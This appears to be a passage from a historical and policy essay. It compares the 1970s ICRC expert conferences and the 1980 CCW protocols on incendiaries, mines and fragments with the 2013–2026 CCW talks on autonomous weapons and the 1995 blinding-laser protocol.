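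W. Hays Parks gave a hostile account of these talks in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (2010). Parks, who had negotiated on the subject for the United States, told a meeting of the American arms industry that the working group had consisted of five people, two from Sweden and three from his own delegation. This cannot be true of the whole process, since the 1979 preparatory group had a Dutch chairman, Robert Akkerman, and its report mentions comments from several delegations. Parks may have been remembering a later stage. But if he is even roughly right, most governments had left the question to the two countries that cared most about it, even though the experts of the 1970s had debated it at length.

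Parks also claimed that Sweden had acted out of opposition to the Vietnam War and to delay NATO's choice of a second rifle calibre while the Swedish arms industry finished a competing rifle. He offered no direct evidence of these motives, and he was defending the ammunition that Sweden had criticised. The timing gives some support to his claim about the rifle, but it may also point to a motive on the American side. NATO chose a 5.56 mm round on 28 October 1980, less than three weeks after the conference ended, and a treaty limit on such ammunition would have been awkward for several of its members.

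The talks may have had some influence on manufacturers. At a symposium in Sweden in 1981, a representative of the Belgian company that had developed the new NATO bullet said the bullet's design respected the UN's humanitarian recommendations. Parks replied that the conference had made no such recommendations for small arms. Later tests found that the bullet caused wounds much like those of its predecessor.

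Cluster weapons and fuel-air explosives received far less attention. The preparatory conference discussed them briefly in plenary, ran out of time and recommended further study. Mexico was by then the only state with a draft ban on cluster weapons. States did not agree on a ban until 2008, outside the CCW.

### What produced the result

Napalm and cluster bombs are useful to compare because both caused terrible injuries, American forces used both heavily in Vietnam, and the same negotiators dealt with both. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) attributes their different outcomes largely to public attention. Rosert analysed the content of *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from January 1945 to October 1980, along with records of the ICRC process, the General Assembly and the UN conference, and coded each document twice.

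The newspapers gave napalm 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. They reported protests and other mobilising events over napalm 14 times as often, and statements shaming its makers or users eight times as often. Press coverage of napalm during the Korean War made it easier for critics to revive the issue over Vietnam. Napalm was also easier to picture because readers associated it with fire and burns, while descriptions of cluster bombs rarely explained the injuries they caused.

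The gap persisted in the negotiations. Rosert found that napalm at first received 5.8 times as much attention as cluster munitions. The ratio fell to 2.6 at the next session, when the states seeking bans pressed both issues, and rose to 4.4 in 1976. In the General Assembly it was above 20. She describes Lucerne and Lugano as sessions of the Ad Hoc Committee, although UN records show that they were separate meetings. She lists the committee's records but not those of the two weapons conferences, so her ratios probably refer to the committee's debates, which makes her study a weaker guide to what the experts contributed.

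They play little part in her account of the final days. The United States was reluctant to accept a protocol on incendiaries, and the Soviet Union would approve one only if the United States did. According to a source she quotes, the memory of the Vietnam protests and the persistence of Sweden and its allies "shamed the U.S., and maybe the Soviet Union too, into a concession". The United States agreed, and the Soviet Union followed. Delegates later said that a weapons treaty without a rule on incendiaries would have looked absurd.

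This explains quite well why Protocol III exists, but less well why the other two protocols do. There was no protest movement against undetectable fragments comparable to the one against napalm, yet the rule on fragments was the easiest to agree on. The view that expert study made agreement possible is more convincing for these two protocols. The experts at Lugano had narrowed the text on fragments almost to its final form, and the mine proposal they discussed became the basis for much of Protocol II. On both subjects, diplomats inherited drafts that already dealt with many of the military objections.

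But study alone was not enough. The research on bullets was the most elaborate for any weapon on the agenda, yet it led only to an appeal for more research. On incendiaries, the two sides still disagreed widely after two expert conferences and several years of diplomacy. More data would probably not have resolved this, because they disagreed mainly about whether soldiers deserved protection from fire and how much military advantage was worth giving up.

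A less flattering explanation is that states accepted only rules that required them to give up little. This fits Protocol I, which hardly affected existing arsenals, and Protocol II, which grew out of a proposal by countries that intended to keep using mines. It also fits the failure to agree on a rule for bullets, when NATO armies were choosing a new one. Rosert rejects a version of this argument, that states regulate only weapons they already consider obsolete. She points out that American forces had used napalm on a massive scale in Vietnam and that opponents of a ban presented studies of its effectiveness. This shows that napalm was still useful, but not that states gave up much by accepting Protocol III, which left most battlefield uses alone.

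Even so, the protocol restricted air forces that wanted to use incendiary weapons against military targets in towns. The United States became bound by it only in 2009, with a reservation that lets the country use them against such targets where it judges that they would cause fewer civilian casualties than other weapons.

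## Expert talks on autonomous weapons and the use of the 1970s precedent, 2013–2026

Governments that wanted to discuss autonomous weapons turned to the CCW in 2013 because it allows states to add protocols on further weapons. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had just reported on autonomous weapons, and in November the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts.

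The consensus rule was part of the CCW's attraction. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a former UN disarmament chief says that a single country can block a mandate in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority, and that this difference clearly mattered to member states.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

The ICRC again gathered experts before states began their talks, in March 2014, and held another meeting in 2016. In May 2014 it presented the highlights of the March meeting to the CCW's first informal meeting on autonomous weapons, as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) records. But this time states ran the main talks themselves. They met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, under French and then German chairs, and in December 2016 created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all member states.

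The group worked slowly. It affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one more in 2019, according to a timeline by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It met for 20 days in 2021 without adopting a substantive report. In 2023 the CCW's members told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired this phase, proposed a rolling text in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on.

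The GGE adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. They describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They also call for safeguards against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much.

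The ICRC complained in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had largely restated general principles. It added that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The Diplomatic Conference had ended similarly in 1977, with general tests but no rule on any particular weapon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

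The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what the GGE should do next. In a working paper, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol quickly. The main proposals and the outcome were as follows, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

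| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

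By mid-week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

Delegations spent most of the last night on a few words. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still required the GGE to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"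 and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Some delegations had insisted on a similar distinction in the Ad Hoc Committee in 1977.

The GGE now has until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. In its report, it must recommend what legal nature the instrument should have, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the group will write the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. It still wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. A diplomat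 from a country that favours new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### Who cites Lucerne and Lugano

Explicit references to the 1970s conferences appear to be rare in this debate. One clear example is Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum from the campaign group to CCW delegates before their first informal meeting. It recounts that Sweden argued at Lucerne and Lugano that using lasers to blind soldiers would cause unnecessary suffering, that participants disagreed on whether anybody was likely to build or use such weapons, and that the discussions "failed to gather any significant support for a ban." The memorandum therefore presents the conferences as the slow start of a later success and does not recommend them as a model for expert talks.

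General appeals to the history of weapons law are much more common. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and the ban on blinding lasers. Its October 2025 position paper (ICRC, 2025) welcomes the past decade's expert and intergovernmental discussions on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists a paper titled "Examples of Existing CCW Protocols" among the GGE's papers for April 2024. People in this debate seem to argue mainly from finished treaties, and less from the meetings that prepared them.

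The most common example is Protocol IV of 1995, which bans blinding laser weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) noted "numerous references" to it at the first informal meeting.

### The blinding laser protocol

Protocol IV on blinding lasers is attractive as a precedent because states adopted it within the CCW, before anyone had used the weapon in war, and without giving up other military lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, adds that both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised fears that cheap weapons would spread to armed groups and repressive governments. It also suggests that the stigma of a ban may have helped keep even states outside the protocol from producing blinding lasers.

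Expert meetings prepared the protocol on blinding lasers more directly than Lucerne and Lugano prepared the first three protocols. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked in the ICRC's legal division, describes the process in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She writes that the subject first came to the ICRC's attention in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. But the ICRC's own conference at Lucerne had discussed lasers twelve years earlier, so that discussion evidently had little lasting effect within the organisation.

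Most governments in 1986 thought laser weapons were science fiction, so the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Participants at the first asked whether anyone was likely to make such weapons in quantity and whether the weapons would usually blind their victims. Specialists then studied the technical and medical questions. The third meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a rule argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, participants disagreed on whether existing law already forbade blinding, but the vast majority favoured a new rule and suggested a CCW protocol. Their task was easier in one respect than that of the 1970s experts, because they could concentrate on a single, well-defined injury.

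Government experts took over in 1994 while preparing the CCW's first Review Conference, whose main subject was landmines. They held four meetings, and discussed lasers during part of the third and in two working sessions at the fourth. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

The American position changed over the following months under pressure from outside the expert meetings. The ICRC had published a brochure on blinding weapons, with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover, and had won over medical and veterans' associations. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May 1995, and 51 senators and members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes,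 and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind people up to a kilometre away. According to Doswald-Beck, these plans ended many ministries' indifference. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations.

States adopted the protocol on 13 October. Mines Action Canada claims that states had put military considerations aside, but Doswald-Beck's account makes this doubtful. France and Britain worried about soldiers who might accidentally blind someone with an ordinary laser, such as a range-finder. A few states with the strongest interest in the subject agreed on the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the rest as the only possible version. Many governments said they would have liked a stricter text.

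In 2015 Human Rights Watch hoped autonomous weapons would follow a similar course. It asked for at least three weeks of expert work in 2016, then negotiations to produce a ban within one or two years. States instead gave the new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a mandate to explore possible recommendations.

### How close the two expert processes are

The ICRC ran the Conference of Government Experts in the 1970s, whereas the similarly named GGE belongs to the CCW's member states and is chaired by diplomats. The ICRC submits papers and statements to the GGE but cannot block a decision. The ICRC's own expert meeting of March 2014, which included both officials and individual specialists, probably resembles the 1973 working group more than the GGE does.

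A more important difference is that a minority at Lugano could prevent a common conclusion but could not keep the majority's view out of the report. The GGE has to adopt its report by consensus, so a government can also object to how the report describes the discussion. This probably helps explain why the group had no substantive report in 2021, and why a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons is missing from the 2026 elements. Although the 1970s procedure was formally weaker, it showed readers more clearly who wanted what.

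Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the GGE's results. Lucerne and Lugano together lasted 55 calendar days, or about 41 weekdays. The GGE has met for only ten days a year since 2022, but the UN's published figures and meeting dates add up to at least 92 meeting days between 2017 and 2026, and the new mandate adds 20 more. A long uninterrupted session, which the GGE has not had, might give delegates less opportunity to return to fixed positions between meetings. Even this may not matter much, since a month at Lugano did not settle the dispute over napalm.

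The subject matter also differs. Doctors can examine the wounds that napalm and rifle bullets cause, although the experts of the 1970s could not agree on a standard test for bullets. Autonomy is a function that designers can build into many kinds of weapon, so it has no characteristic wound to study, and a system's behaviour may depend on its software and surroundings. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2021 that autonomy differs in this way from the weapons that states had previously banned, and that a campaign modelled on those against landmines and blinding lasers was therefore unlikely to work well.

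Supporters of a ban reply that lasers are a general technology too, and that states still prohibited one use of them. This answers the fear that a ban would stop civilian robotics, but it does not fully meet the objection, because the drafters of Protocol IV could define the forbidden weapon by the injury its designers intended. For autonomous weapons, the 1980 protocols on mines and incendiaries may offer a better model, because they mostly regulate where and how armies use a weapon. The GGE's limits on targets, area and duration are rules of this kind.

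Public pressure is considerable but has had less effect on the main opponents so far. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the two organisations renewed their appeal in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In 1980 the memory of protests over napalm helped to shame the United States into a concession. Autonomous weapons have no equally familiar image of injury, which may be one reason governments find it easier to vote against negotiations.

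The consensus rule is the closest similarity, and the most awkward one for supporters of the precedent. In the 1970s states worked by consensus largely out of habit. Governments now use the rule to block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting only if the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. In November 2026 the Review Conference failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

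### More expert talks, or a treaty elsewhere

One argument for continuing expert talks is that they give governments a common account of the facts. The ICRC's laser meetings did this well, and the GGE has at least produced an agreed description of the weapons and a list of precautions. But facts do not always persuade a government that wants to keep its options open. After more than a decade of discussion, the United States still maintained that nobody had shown a need for new limits.

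Supporters also want the main military powers to take part. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that effective rules require the participation of states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would leave the weapons of Japan's neighbours unregulated. But taking part in talks does not commit a government to anything, and a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it.

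Critics object above all to the delay. The laser protocol came six years after the ICRC's first expert meeting on the subject, while the GGE's next report is due 14 years after the first meetings on autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, armies are fielding more of these systems. Defenders of the CCW can answer that the American reversal on lasers came only weeks before the 1995 conference, so a long deadlock can end suddenly. But that reversal followed a focused campaign in Washington over a weapon the Pentagon could do without, and autonomy probably matters far more to military planners.

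The other complaint is that consensus yields weak rules. Human Rights Watch has argued that the CCW "has run its course" on this subject and that willing states should negotiate elsewhere, by majority vote and with a deadline. States have done something similar before. When the CCW's members only tightened their restrictions on landmines in 1996, other governments and campaigners pressed for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and states agreed to one in a separate treaty in 1997. In 2006 an Austrian delegate told the CCW's Third Review Conference that five years of intensive work had failed to produce a protocol on other mines, according to a United Nations record. In 2008 states concluded a treaty banning cluster munitions, also outside the CCW.

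Critics usually reply that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Advocates of a separate process accept this drawback because they expect a clear ban to influence states that stay outside it, as they believe happened with blinding lasers. Such influence is harder to count on with autonomous weapons, which several armies already value and whose software outsiders cannot easily inspect. Blix's argument that a ban on using napalm needs no inspectors is also hard to apply here, because an investigator who finds a wrecked drone may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose its target.
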